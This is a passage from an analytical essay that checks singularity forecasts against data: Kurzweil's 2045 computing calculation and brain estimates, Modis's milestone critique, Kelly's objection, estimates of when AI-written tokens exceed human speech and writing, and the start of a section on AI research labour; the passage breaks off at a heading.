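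If growth really is hyperbolic, it cannot continue past t0, so the pattern must break by then. That was enough for von Foerster's argument about population control, and he was right that the pattern would break before 2026.

But this defence removes most of what made the date interesting, starting with its precision. Population growth peaked 58 years before von Foerster's pole, and the total fell below his curve about thirty years before it. Eighty years may be only 4 per cent of recorded history, but a forecast with a margin of error as long as a human lifetime is little help to anyone planning for the 2030s or 2040s. Bellina and colleagues go further. They argue that the location of the pole gives almost no information about when growth will end, because resource limits and other outside causes end it, and the simple equations leave these out.

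A breakdown in the curve also doesn't predict what comes next, because a breakthrough, a collapse or a gentle slowdown could follow. Roodman accepts this. He reads his own result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, with a large rise in output, most plausibly through AI, as one possibility and a collapse as another. Population is the one case where we have seen this pattern of growth end, and there growth slowed as families had fewer children.

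## Kurzweil's comparison of computers with all human brains

Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045 by extending the falling price of computing to the year when newly built computers would outperform all human brains by a margin he considered large enough. This method doesn't require a curve that reaches infinity. It relies on a small set of numbers, several of which we can now compare with what happened.

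### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the principle that evolution, first biological and then technological, speeds up because each stage supplies better tools for creating the next. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his 2005 book, available from the Kurzweil Library, he writes that the rate of paradigm shifts, his term for basic changes of technical approach, doubles every decade. He also writes that the power of information technology, such as the computing a dollar buys, doubles about every year, and that this rate is rising because cheaper technology attracts more money for research.

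He had given a mathematical version three years earlier, in a discussion with the philosopher Max More (More and Kurzweil, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, 2002). Call the knowledge of how to build computers W and the computing power a dollar buys V. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate of knowledge rises along with the spending, and the result is a "double exponential", an exponential whose growth rate is also growing exponentially. (The simplified formula he printed grows more slowly than this, because its exponent rises only with the square of time. The curve he fitted to the data is a true double exponential.)

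The roboticist Hans Moravec told Kurzweil that this was too pessimistic, since independent inventions multiply one another's effects. If V rises exponentially with W, both become infinite on a finite date. The two men agreed that Moravec's version was too optimistic, but the same thing happens even if V rises only with the square of W. Kurzweil noticed that it also follows from his own assumptions if spending rises in proportion to knowledge. He chose a version of the law in which V and W stay finite at every date, but whether they do depends on an assumption that neither man had measured.

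Kurzweil's claim that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000 also rests on the rate doubling every decade. You get about that number by crediting each decade with the rate reached at its end. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years. Kurzweil added that the next "twenty years" of progress would take fourteen years and the twenty after that only seven, which Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, thought absurd if taken literally. If the periods went on halving, they would add up to 28 years and progress would become infinite in 2028. But this objection applies more to Kurzweil's loose wording than to his law, because a rate that doubles every decade gives periods of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, which shrink more and more slowly and have no finite sum.

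Kurzweil used charts of milestones to measure the speed of evolution over billions of years. The charts plot the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them is a factor of ten. The origin of life and the first complex cells are two billion years apart, while the personal computer and the World Wide Web are fourteen years apart. The events between them lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil argued that the line didn't depend on his choice of events, because a chart combining fifteen lists from different sources showed the same trend.

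### Modis on the milestones

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had compiled those lists, and he became one of the book's sharpest critics. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) described how weak his own data were. Only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. One of the other three came without dates, which he added himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. The agreement among the lists is therefore less impressive than it looks on the chart.

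Modis also suspected that the acceleration might be an illusion, because people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anybody would have heard of either in a thousand years. This bias towards recent events could produce the straight line by itself. If a historian picks one event from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 years ago and one from 10 years ago, each gap is nine tenths of the time back to the earlier event, so the points lie on a straight line whatever happened in history. The gaps also shrink towards zero at the date on which the historian draws the chart.

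To turn 28 clusters of milestones into a measure of change, Modis assumed that all were equally important, and defined importance as the change an event brought multiplied by the time until the next one. The shorter the gap after a milestone, the more change it therefore counts as having brought. He fitted both an exponential and the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve to the results. The logistic fitted slightly better, which he called a weak argument in its favour.

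The exponential fit put the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and infinite change soon after the start of 2022. Each gap between milestones is about half the one before, so change that grows exponentially with milestone number grows hyperbolically with time. The logistic fit put the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078. Modis (2024) reported in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* that none of the five milestones forecast by the exponential fit had appeared.

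This counts against the exponential, though Modis was assessing his own work. His milestone from the middle of the twentieth century combines DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, and a generous judge could combine the smartphone, gene editing and language models in the same way. Even so, it would be hard to find five such milestones by 2021.

Modis's criticism of the milestones is convincing, but his argument that growth was about to run out has held up less well, because he had no reliable way to tell where the ceilings were. He concluded from US oil production, transistor counts and world population that by the time an exponential trend seriously affects society, it has at most a fourteenfold increase left before its ceiling. Kurzweil had said in 2005 that information technology was just reaching this stage, and he says in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that the computing a dollar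 buys has since increased about 11,200 times. Modis also expected internet use outside the United States and Europe to level off at 33 per cent of the population, at least until a new wave began, but about two thirds of the world was online by 2023.

### The 2045 calculation

The milestone charts do not produce the date. For that, Kurzweil used a separate calculation about computing power, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructed with page references. He took a brain to perform about 10^16 operations per second and rounded the number of people up to ten billion, which makes 10^26 for all of humanity. He also expected the world to spend $10^12, a trillion dollars, on computing each year by 2030. The rest is multiplication:

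| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second that $1,000 buys | 10^17 | 10^26 |
| Thousand-dollar purchases in a year | 10^9 | 10^9 |
| Computing power produced in a year | 10^26 | 10^35 |
| All human brains | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Ratio of machines to brains | 1 | 10^9 |

Kurzweil predicted that in the early 2030s, one year's production of computers would equal all human brains in capacity. He said this would not be the singularity, which he set at 2045 because the machine intelligence created in that year would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today" (Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near*, questions and answers).

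The table shows that the billion is the number of $1,000 purchases in a trillion dollars. Kurzweil's condition amounts to requiring that $1,000 buy as much computing as all human brains provide, and the size of that budget has nothing to do with minds. If he had chosen $1 million, the same table would have given a millionfold excess and an earlier singularity.

The two columns are also hard to reconcile. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 in about thirteen years requires computing per dollar to grow almost fivefold a year, doubling every five months. If it doubles once a year, as Kurzweil said it was doing in 2005, the increase takes thirty years and the second column moves to the early 2060s. He expected growth to speed up, but under the formula he published in 2002, computing per dollar grows only about 2.7-fold a year by 2045. Elsewhere he forecast that $1,000 would buy a thousand brains' worth,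 or 10^19, by 2030. From that starting point, the required growth is about threefold a year, much closer to his formula, but parity would then have come years before the early 2030s.

AI Impacts pointed out that the calculation wrongly compares one year's production of computers with the whole stock of brains. Counting the whole stock of computers would bring each date forward by only one year if that stock doubles every year and no computers wear out, because half of it is then always less than a year old. The missing software is a more serious problem. Kurzweil agreed that hardware was not enough, and expected scientists to supply the software by working out how the brain operates. He thought they would have effective models of every brain region by the mid-2020s, and that human-level AI would follow by 2029. Nobody has such models today, but AI software has improved greatly because companies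 trained it on huge amounts of text and other data, an approach that Kurzweil's calculation did not include.

### Why a billion?

Kurzweil rejected parity because he thought matching human intelligence would not yet expand it profoundly enough. This is sensible but incomplete. AI Impacts objected that he never explained why society would be transformed in the mid-2040s but not in the early 2030s. At most, the billionfold figure looks like an upper bound, a point by which something dramatic should surely have happened. A later section discusses whether parity in any unit marks a threshold.

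Kurzweil came closer to giving a reason for choosing a billionfold in an interview reported in the NZ Herald. He said that if people create something "thousands of times — or millions of times — more powerful than the brain", they cannot anticipate what it will do. This is Vinge's argument about the limits of prediction, and it supports some margin, but not a billionfold in particular. If a thousandfold is enough, the singularity should come about a third of the way from parity to a billionfold, or around 2036 on Kurzweil's own dates.

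The 2045 date is also older than the book. In the 2002 discussion, Kurzweil estimated "around 2045", although by his formula $1,000 would not buy computing power equal to all of humanity's until 2049. He explained the date by saying that a machine that passed the Turing test, by holding a written conversation that judges could not tell from a person's, would not immediately change human identity, and that biotechnology, nanotechnology and other fields would need some years to mature.

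That is a better argument than the figure of a billion. As More pointed out, businesses used computers for decades before the effect showed up in productivity statistics in the mid-1990s, because they first had to reorganise their work. A delay of fifteen years between human-level AI and a transformed society seems quite plausible. But then the date depends on how quickly people and institutions adapt, and we can't work that out from a multiple of computing power. More himself would say only that the singularity would probably come between 2020 and 2100, and his best guess was around the middle of the century.

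### How much the brain estimate matters

Critics most often attack Kurzweil's estimate that a brain performs 10^16 operations per second. In the 2002 version, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16. He acknowledged that some estimates were a hundred times lower.

In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by starting from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose function engineers understood best. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes about 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which brings the total to 10^14 instructions per second.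 The method's advantage is that it starts from programs that worked, but it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computation for its size as the retina.

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough survey of the question. His main method counts the signals that pass through the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons. Each synapse passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce each signal's effect, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith compared this range with estimates from other methods, such as scaling up from artificial systems that imitate a known part of the brain and calculating the most computing that the brain's energy supply could support. He thought 10^15 operations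 per second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, which might be very hard to create.

Carlsmith's range covers a factor of 10,000, and Kurzweil's figure lies inside it. Fortunately for Kurzweil, even an error that large moves the date by less than twenty years at the growth rates considered below. Suppose computing grows by a factor g each year. After t years it has grown by g^t, so to reach a target F times higher it needs an extra t years, where g^t = F. Taking logarithms gives

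shift in years = ln F / ln g.

The table applies this to three growth rates. The first is the sixteen-month doubling time for computing per dollar in Kurzweil's 2024 book. The second is the yearly doubling in his 2005 book. The third is the growth of the world's stock of AI chips since 2022, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in January 2026 at about 3.3-fold a year.

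| Error in the target | g = 1.68 | g = 2 | g = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.4 years | 3.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 100 times | 8.9 years | 6.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 10,000 times | 17.7 years | 13.3 years | 7.7 years |
| 1 billion times | 39.9 years | 29.9 years | 17.4 years |

Kurzweil was therefore right that, while growth is fast, a tenfold or hundredfold error in estimating the brain's computing capacity has little effect on the date of parity. If Moravec's estimate is right and Kurzweil's is a hundred times too high, the stock of AI chips reaches parity with all human brains less than four years earlier.

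But the last row applies to Kurzweil's own unexplained choice of a billionfold excess. This choice affects the date most, delaying the singularity by 17 to 40 years compared with parity, more than twice as much as the whole of Carlsmith's range does.

The date is also sensitive to the growth rate. Getting from 10^17 to 10^26 takes seventeen years at 3.3-fold growth a year and forty at the sixteen-month doubling. The formula also assumes steady growth. If growth instead levels off, as on a logistic curve, an error in the brain estimate could determine whether computing ever reaches the target.

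### Where computing stands now

Kurzweil's forecasts for the largest machines have held up well. He expected supercomputers to reach 10^16 operations per second around 2010, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011.

Kurzweil's price forecasts have not held up. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 operations per second by 2020. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a standard unit for AI computing, performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for AI, and has typically cost around $30,000. That comes to about 3 × 10^13 operations per second for $1,000. Newer chips do better, especially at lower precision, but even a generous figure of 10^14 for 2026 is one hundredth of what he expected by 2020. His 2002 formula gives 10^17 for 2026, a thousand times that generous figure.

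Kurzweil's later figures show the same thing. If computing per dollar had doubled every year from 2005 to 2023, it would have increased about 262,000 times, but he reports an increase of 11,200 times after inflation. The 2024 book says "we have kept on schedule", but computing per dollar had fallen behind the 2005 schedule by a factor of 23. Starting from 10^14 today, doubling every sixteen months would bring $1,000 of computing to 10^17 in about 2040 and to 10^26 in about 2080.

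Kurzweil's comparison looks much better when judged by total computing power, because people have spent so much on it. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López's *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011) was an early attempt to measure the total. They estimated the number of computing devices of each kind in the world, multiplied by their performance, and found that general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007, after growth of 58 per cent a year since 1986.

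For scale, Hilbert and López compared the world's computers in 2007 with a single human brain, which they estimated could produce at most 10^17 nerve impulses per second. They said the two were roughly in the same range, though the computers were 64 times ahead. A nerve impulse is not the same as a computer instruction, so we shouldn't read much into the ratio. But the comparison shows how far computers were from matching all of humanity two years after Kurzweil's book, when by his count they matched 640 people.

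Epoch AI estimated that the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. At 10^15 operations per second each, that is 1.5 × 10^22, or about 1.5 million brains by Kurzweil's count. His figure for all human brains, 10^26, is almost 7,000 times larger. If the total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will reach that figure in 2033, which is about when Kurzweil predicted, even though his price forecast was far too optimistic. At the same rate, it would exceed the figure a billionfold in about 2050.

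However, this growth comes largely from rising spending. If computing per dollar improves 1.68-fold a year, spending on chips has to almost double every year to sustain the growth. Over the 7.4 years or so that it takes to reach parity, spending would rise about 140-fold, from $200 billion a year to $28 trillion, around a quarter of what the whole world now produces. Reaching parity by 2033 would therefore require either that increase in spending or much faster improvement in the chips. For a billionfold excess by 2050, spending would have to rise millions of times over, which is impossible unless AI has already transformed the economy, so using that growth to predict the date of the singularity is circular.

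### Kelly's objection

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, raised a more basic objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006). An exponential curve has no special point, so people at any time could conclude that a singularity was just ahead of them, but it would never arrive. The milestone charts have the same problem, since their events cluster near whatever date the chart-maker calls the present.

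Kurzweil replied that he had in mind the event horizon around a black hole, where density is finite but an outsider has trouble seeing in, and was not predicting a point of infinity. The book is consistent with this, since it says growth rates will stay finite and will only *look* like a break in history to people who have not enhanced their minds.

This answers an objection about infinity, not Kelly's point that nothing on the curve identifies a particular date. A limit on foresight doesn't identify one either, because it moves with the observer. Kurzweil had said much the same to More in 2002, agreeing that the horizon could keep receding as people got better at understanding change.

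Kurzweil's statements about the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and then explosive, support Kelly's side. Modis pointed out that the apparent bend moves when you change the height of the chart. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach the knee, and in 2024 that we had entered the sharply steepening part in the early 2020s. His date for the bend had moved more than fifteen years later, as we would expect if Kelly is right.

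Kurzweil could give a better answer, based on his frequent observation that machines keep improving while the capacity of biological brains is essentially fixed. A fixed level gives an exponential curve a special point, the date on which the curve passes that level. An exponential trend in temperature would have no special point of its own, but water would still boil at 100 degrees. However, computers pass human brains in the early 2030s, and Kurzweil says that this is not the singularity. To place the singularity at a billion times the human total, he would need evidence that something changes there, as it does when water boils, and he offers none.

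### What the 2024 book changed

*The Singularity is Nearer* keeps Kurzweil's dates of 2029 for AI that passes a demanding Turing test and 2045 for the singularity. It calls the singularity a metaphor and says that rates of change will not become infinite. The doubling time for computing per dollar has lengthened from about a year to about sixteen months. By the shift formula, a billionfold increase now takes ten years longer, but the book does not move the 2045 date.

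The description of the event has changed more. Kurzweil now defines the singularity as people merging with AI, through "virtual neurons in the cloud" connected to their brains, and so gaining millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. The cover shortens this to a millionfold increase in intelligence. That figure compares one person's enhanced mind with the same person's brain, while the earlier figure of a billion compared the machines built in one year with all human brains together, so the lower number does not mean that he reduced his estimate.

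Between 2005 and 2024, Kurzweil used a third version that combined the number from 2005 with the meaning from 2024. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* quotes him as saying people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI.

Under the new definition, giving eight billion people a millionfold increase would take about 10^32 operations per second, roughly a thousandth of the 10^35 in the 2005 calculation. If computing power doubled every year, it would reach the smaller target ten years earlier. The world's AI chips at the end of 2025 had enough computing power to provide a millionfold increase for one person, but nobody knew how to connect them to a brain.

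## Comparing words and tokens produced by machines and people

Kurzweil compared what computers could do with what brains can do. Now that language models produce text, machines and people can also be compared by how much they write. Several writers have estimated how many words people and machines each produce in a day and tried to find the date of parity, when the two totals are equal. That date depends heavily on what they count.

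### From a post on X to a predicted month

In February 2024, Altman estimated that OpenAI generated about 100 billion words a day and that everybody on Earth together produced about 100 trillion, a thousand times as many. His post is reproduced in The Independent's *ChatGPT creators OpenAI are generating 100 billion words per day, CEO says*. He didn't show how he got these figures, but 100 trillion words a day is roughly 12,000 per person, which is reasonable.

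By August 2025, Sam Altman expected ChatGPT to overtake people "at some point" if it kept growing at the same rate, Axios reported in *Sam Altman* (2025). In a December interview, which Kantrowitz (2025) published as *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math*, Altman guessed that a leading AI company was generating somewhat more than 10 trillion tokens a day. He said one company's models would come to produce more than "all of humanity put together", then ten times and a hundred times as much. *Output per frontier AI model* (Alan Thompson, 2026) quotes the passage.

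Altman gave no date, but his figures imply one. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so 100 billion words is about 133 billion tokens. Growth from there to 10 trillion tokens in 22 months is slightly more than tenfold a year. At that rate, one company would pass 176 trillion tokens a day, the human total that Thompson uses, around March 2027.

A chart by the investment firm ARK Invest shows AI's yearly written output passing people's in 2025. In *What does it mean when humans have spent 500 years writing*, a post on an AI vendor's blog, GPTProto Official reads the human line as rising from about 5 trillion words a year to about 50 trillion over five centuries. But 50 trillion words a year is only 17 a day for each person alive, too few to include many emails or text messages. At the rate Altman gave in early 2024, OpenAI alone would have written 36 trillion words in a year.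 With Google's models added, machines would probably have passed 50 trillion in 2024, a year earlier than on the chart. The blogger may have misread the logarithmic chart, or ARK may be counting a narrow kind of writing.

Thompson, who writes a newsletter about AI, published the most detailed estimate on 26 February 2026. He projected that all AI models combined would out-produce humanity by June 2026, and that a single company's models would do so by January 2027.

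### How Thompson reached June 2026

For the human side, Thompson (2026) starts with speech. A 2007 study had estimated that people speak about 16,000 words a day. A replication in 2024, with 2,197 participants, reduced this to about 13,000. Thompson adds 3,000 words for writing and typing, a figure for which he gives no source. The rest is multiplication:

16,000 words × 1.33 tokens per word × 8.3 billion people ≈ 176 trillion tokens a day.

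This estimate is rough because it assumes that babies produce as many words as adults, and that people who cannot write produce 3,000 written words a day. Earlier the same month, Thompson had assumed 20,000 words a day for each of 8 billion people, which gives 213 trillion tokens a day. An error of that size hardly matters while machine output grows tenfold a year, because the higher figure delays parity by only a month.

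Machine output is harder to estimate, because companies rarely say how much their models write. Most report tokens "processed", which include both output and input (everything the model reads, including the user's question, any attached documents and the earlier conversation). Where Thompson has only a combined total, he assumes three input tokens for every output token and counts a quarter of the total as output. For Anthropic and xAI, which disclose less, he estimates output from revenue or the number of chips.

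Little evidence supports the 3:1 ratio. Thompson calls it typical of chat, but on the same page he mentions estimates that input makes up only about 5 per cent of chat. He also tries to check the ratio against the 1.3 quadrillion (1,300 trillion) tokens that Google processed in a month, treating 300 trillion of them as output. But that number comes from a statement by Altman about an AI company's daily output, and Google has not published its own split between input and output.

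Thompson's estimates add up to roughly 60 trillion tokens of output a day at the end of 2025. He then multiplies every company's output by ten each year. At that rate, the total grows by a factor of 2.9 in 0.47 years and reaches 176 trillion in the middle of June 2026. The largest producer on his list, the Chinese company ByteDance, started at 15.75 trillion. It would have to grow by a factor of 11 to reach 176 trillion by itself, which takes slightly more than a year, until January 2027.

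### Checking the projection

Since February, Google and Chinese official bodies have published new totals. The last column applies Thompson's ratio.

| Date (2026) | What the figure covers | Processed per day (trillions) | Output at 3:1 (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | China, National Data Administration | 140 | 35 |
| May | Google, all products | 107 | 27 |
| June | China, CAICT, a research academy | 500 | 125 |
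| October | Google, direct use of its models by developers | 46 | 12 |

In the spring, Google and China together processed about 247 trillion tokens a day. At Thompson's ratio of written to processed tokens, their models wrote about 62 trillion of these, roughly a third of the human total of 176 trillion. Counting every processed token as written would wrongly put machines ahead of people.

China's figure then appeared to jump to about 500 trillion tokens a day in June, according to a CAICT estimate reported in Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026). This too includes input, since TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) describes it as a measure of total processing activity. Adding Google's May figure gives 607 trillion processed and 152 trillion written. If OpenAI was still writing at least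 the 10 trillion that Altman had mentioned in December, the written total is 162 trillion. Thompson's date therefore looks quite good by his own method, since Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and everyone else needed to supply only another 14 trillion.

But this estimate depends on the jump in China's count, which is suspicious. The official count had grown by 40 per cent between December and March. To reach 500 trillion by June, it would have needed to grow by more than 250 per cent in the next three months. CAICT also said the June figure was nearly four times December's, which implies at least 125 trillion in December, when the official count was 100 trillion. CAICT may count more kinds of use than the government does. If the official count grew by another 40 per cent to June, China and Google together wrote about 76 trillion tokens a day, which was still some way short of parity.

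Zhang (2026), in *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years*, noted that no independent data were immediately available to verify the official numbers. The numbers are also hard to reconcile. People's Daily Online's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026) gives a yearly total equal to 58 trillion a day. According to Tang (2026), in *China's data production hits 52.26 zettabytes in 2025*, daily use rose from just over 1 trillion at the start of that year to 100 trillion at the end. If it had grown at a steady percentage rate, the daily average would have been only about 21 trillion. Either most of the increase came early in the year, or the two figures measure different things. On 17 November, the business news site 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) still gave "over 500 trillion" as the latest daily figure.

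Growth outside China has been slower than Thompson assumed. Interconnects (2025), a newsletter on AI, lists Google's monthly totals, which rose almost fiftyfold in a year, from 9.7 trillion tokens in April 2024 to 480 trillion in April 2025. By May 2026 they had reached 3.2 quadrillion, less than seven times the April 2025 total. Developers' direct use of Google's models grew about 4.6-fold in a year, from 7 billion tokens a minute (Storyboard18, *Sundar Pichai hails Google-parent Alphabet's first $100 billion quarter*, 2025) to nearly 32 billion (Search Engine Roundtable, *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%*, 2026). If output grows fivefold a year instead of tenfold, parity is delayed only from mid-June to the end of August 2026.

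The share of tokens that models write matters more, and outsiders don't know it. If it is a quarter, machines have probably passed Thompson's human total by now, or will soon. If it is a tenth, June's 607 trillion tokens included only 61 trillion of output. So even if we accept the rest of Thompson's method, nobody can currently show that machines have passed the human total.

### Counting the same text twice

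Output's share of tokens may be falling, because an AI agent works in many steps and the model usually rereads the whole record of the task before each one. Suppose an agent takes twenty steps, writes 1,000 tokens in each, and rereads all its earlier writing every time. It reads nothing before the first step, 1,000 tokens before the second, and so on up to 19,000 before the last. In total it reads 190,000 tokens and writes 20,000, a ratio of 9.5 to 1, even without counting the web pages and files it reads. Applying Thompson's 3:1 ratio to the total of 210,000 tokens would give 52,500 tokens of output, more than two and a half times what the agent wrote. Thompson acknowledges that agents and coding tools read more for each token they write, but still applies 3:1.

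Adding up companies' figures can also count the same token twice. Microsoft's Azure cloud service processed more than 100 trillion tokens in one quarter of early 2025, according to Interconnects. Azure runs OpenAI's models for its customers, so adding Microsoft's total to OpenAI's could count some requests twice. Including OpenRouter's total could do the same, because OpenRouter passes requests on to models that other companies run. Thompson's page lists 60.2 trillion Claude tokens that Meta's staff used in a month, which belong in Anthropic's total. It also lists Google Cloud's 23 trillion tokens a day, which are presumably part of Google's 107 trillion. Google's total overlaps much less with China's, because Google offers few AI services in China.

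### What should count as a word?

Many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and users often see little of this text. By Thompson's figures, reasoning models use 10 to 40 times as many tokens per query. He counts this reasoning text but does not count human thought, although people also think before they speak.

We could treat machines and people alike by excluding the machines' reasoning or by including people's. For the first option, suppose that only a tenth of model output is visible answers. For the second, suppose, purely for illustration, that people think in words for sixteen waking hours a day at 150 words a minute, an ordinary speaking pace. This adds 144,000 words a day to Thompson's 16,000. The table shows how each choice changes the date, starting from 60 trillion tokens of machine output at the end of 2025 and assuming tenfold growth.

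| What counts | Human tokens per day (trillions) | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| All machine output, human writing only | 33 | late September 2025 |
| All machine output, human speech and writing | 176 | mid-June 2026 |
| Visible machine output, human speech and writing | 176 | mid-June 2027 |
| All machine output, human speech, writing and inner speech | 1,770 | mid-June 2027 |

Treating thought consistently, in either way, delays parity by about a year. Leaving out human speech divides the human total by about five and brings parity forward by nearly nine months, into 2025. ARK counts only writing, so its date needn't conflict with Thompson's, although the human total on ARK's chart remains hard to explain.

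I think there is a decent case for leaving speech out, because most of it is conversation that nobody records. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of public human-written text good enough for training models at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If Thompson is right, people produce 300 trillion tokens in less than two days, about four fifths of them by talking. But much machine output is conversation too, so a fair comparison of writing would also have to leave out chatbots' small talk.

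Every token also counts the same, whatever it contains. If a million people ask for a summary of the same report, the machine total grows by a million summaries. An agent's discarded drafts count in full even if nobody reads them. The count can also err in the other direction, since Interconnects suspects that Google generates some search summaries once and shows them to thousands of people. The human total also includes plenty of repetition. Nobody has measured how much of either total is original or useful, so the comparison doesn't show whether machines or people produce more such text.

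Some of the tokens in Google's totals represent images, sound and video rather than words. *詞元”重構AI時代商業生態* (2026), from the Hong Kong news agency 中評社, reports that one ByteDance model uses more than a million tokens to generate a minute of video. At the usual rate, a million tokens convert to 750,000 words, as many as one person produces in 47 days by Thompson's count. Epoch AI used about 30 tokens a second, or 1,800 a minute, when it converted video into an equivalent amount of text. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 500, so a total that includes video can't be used to work out how many words machines have produced.

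### Digital storage and DNA

An older comparison counts bytes instead of words. *Information in the Biosphere* (Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp, 2016) compared the world's digital storage with the information in DNA. DNA has four chemical letters, so each letter carries two bits and four letters make a byte. Each human cell contains about 6.2 billion letters. Counting one copy of the genome for each of the 7.2 billion people alive at the time gives about 10^19 bytes. Digital devices held about 5 × 10^21 bytes in 2014, about 500 times as much.

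All the DNA in all the cells on Earth comes to about 10^37 bytes. Gillings and his co-authors calculated that digital storage would match this in about 110 years if it continued to grow at its recent rate of 30 to 38 per cent a year. The 110 years fits the top of that range, and at 30 per cent it would take about 135. If storage had always grown at those rates, it would have passed the DNA of all living people in the early or middle 1990s. The crossing date therefore shifts by more than a century depending on whether we count the DNA of all life or only that of people. Counting copies also affects the result, because the calculation includes each person's genome in full even though any two are almost identical.

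The paper argued that digital information is becoming a new stage in evolution, comparable to the appearance of DNA or of language, because computers copy it accurately, it varies, and some versions spread better than others. Biological and digital information might then compete, or combine into something like a superorganism in which each does the informational tasks it does best. The size of the digital total makes this more plausible, but the argument depends mainly on how digital information is copied and changes. The paper did not use either crossing to date a singularity.

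The text that China's AI models process may exceed everything people say, but it is a tiny share of the country's data when measured in bytes. China produced 52.26 zettabytes of data in 2025, according to Tang, and a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes. System software and AI together generated just over half of it, overtaking connected devices such as sensors as the largest source. But at about four bytes each, the 21.1 quadrillion tokens that China's models processed that year come to less than 0.0002 per cent of the total.

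### What the counts do measure

Token totals are a useful measure of demand for inference (running trained models to answer requests), which matters to anyone planning data centres or setting prices. CAICT found that the average price of model services in China, adjusted for different billing methods, rose from 6.8 to 13.46 yuan between the second half of 2025 and 2026. Use rose at the same time. When customers buy much more at a higher price, demand has clearly gone up.

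Token counts are a poor measure of how much work gets done. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI's heaviest user uses about 100 billion tokens a month. At the 3:1 ratio, that person's models write as much each day as 39,000 people say and write, but this doesn't show that they do as much work as 39,000 people. Zheng Weimin, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told Global Times' *Token calls exceed 140 trillion* (2026) that paying employees by token use would be unreasonable. He said an agent may use 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens as a simple question.

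Zheng prefers to count the AI agents completing tasks each day, a measure proposed by Robin Li, the founder of the search company Baidu. The research firm IDC put the number of active agents worldwide at 28.6 million in 2025 and expects 79.4 million in 2026. Counting agents comes closer to measuring results, but it treats an agent that books a hotel the same as one that writes a large program. The next section covers attempts to solve this problem by using human researchers as the unit for machine work.

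Counts of published text can show how much of what people might read comes from machines, which token totals cannot. The marketing firm Graphite sampled 55,400 English-language web articles published between January 2020 and March 2026 and ran them through three programs that try to detect AI writing. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the AI share of new articles has stayed at around half since early 2025. An earlier Graphite study, described in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), found that AI articles briefly outnumbered human ones in November 2024. A 2022 Europol report had estimated that AI would generate 90 per cent of online content by 2026.

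These figures are imperfect because detectors make mistakes and many articles are partly human and partly AI. Still, Google's monthly token total grew twentyfold between February 2025 and May 2026, while the AI share of new web articles barely changed. Most of the extra tokens evidently went to uses other than published articles, such as private answers, code, video and agents re-reading their own work.

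## Comparing machine and human research labour

Token counts give a discarded draft the same weight as a discovery. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, avoids this by measuring AI research effort as the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would be needed to contribute as much as AI does. AI reaches parity when it adds as much to the world's research as doubling the number of human researchers would.

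Comparing research labour is the strongest of the aggregate-output comparisons, because its unit depends on results and because research could produce better machines. The argument is that human research effort grows by a few per cent a year, while AI research effort grows far faster from a small base. AI effort barely affects the total at first, but once it is about as large as human effort, the total would grow at nearly the AI rate and technological progress would speed up too. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that a century's worth of technological progress would then take less than ten years.

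### Twenty-five times as many copies each year

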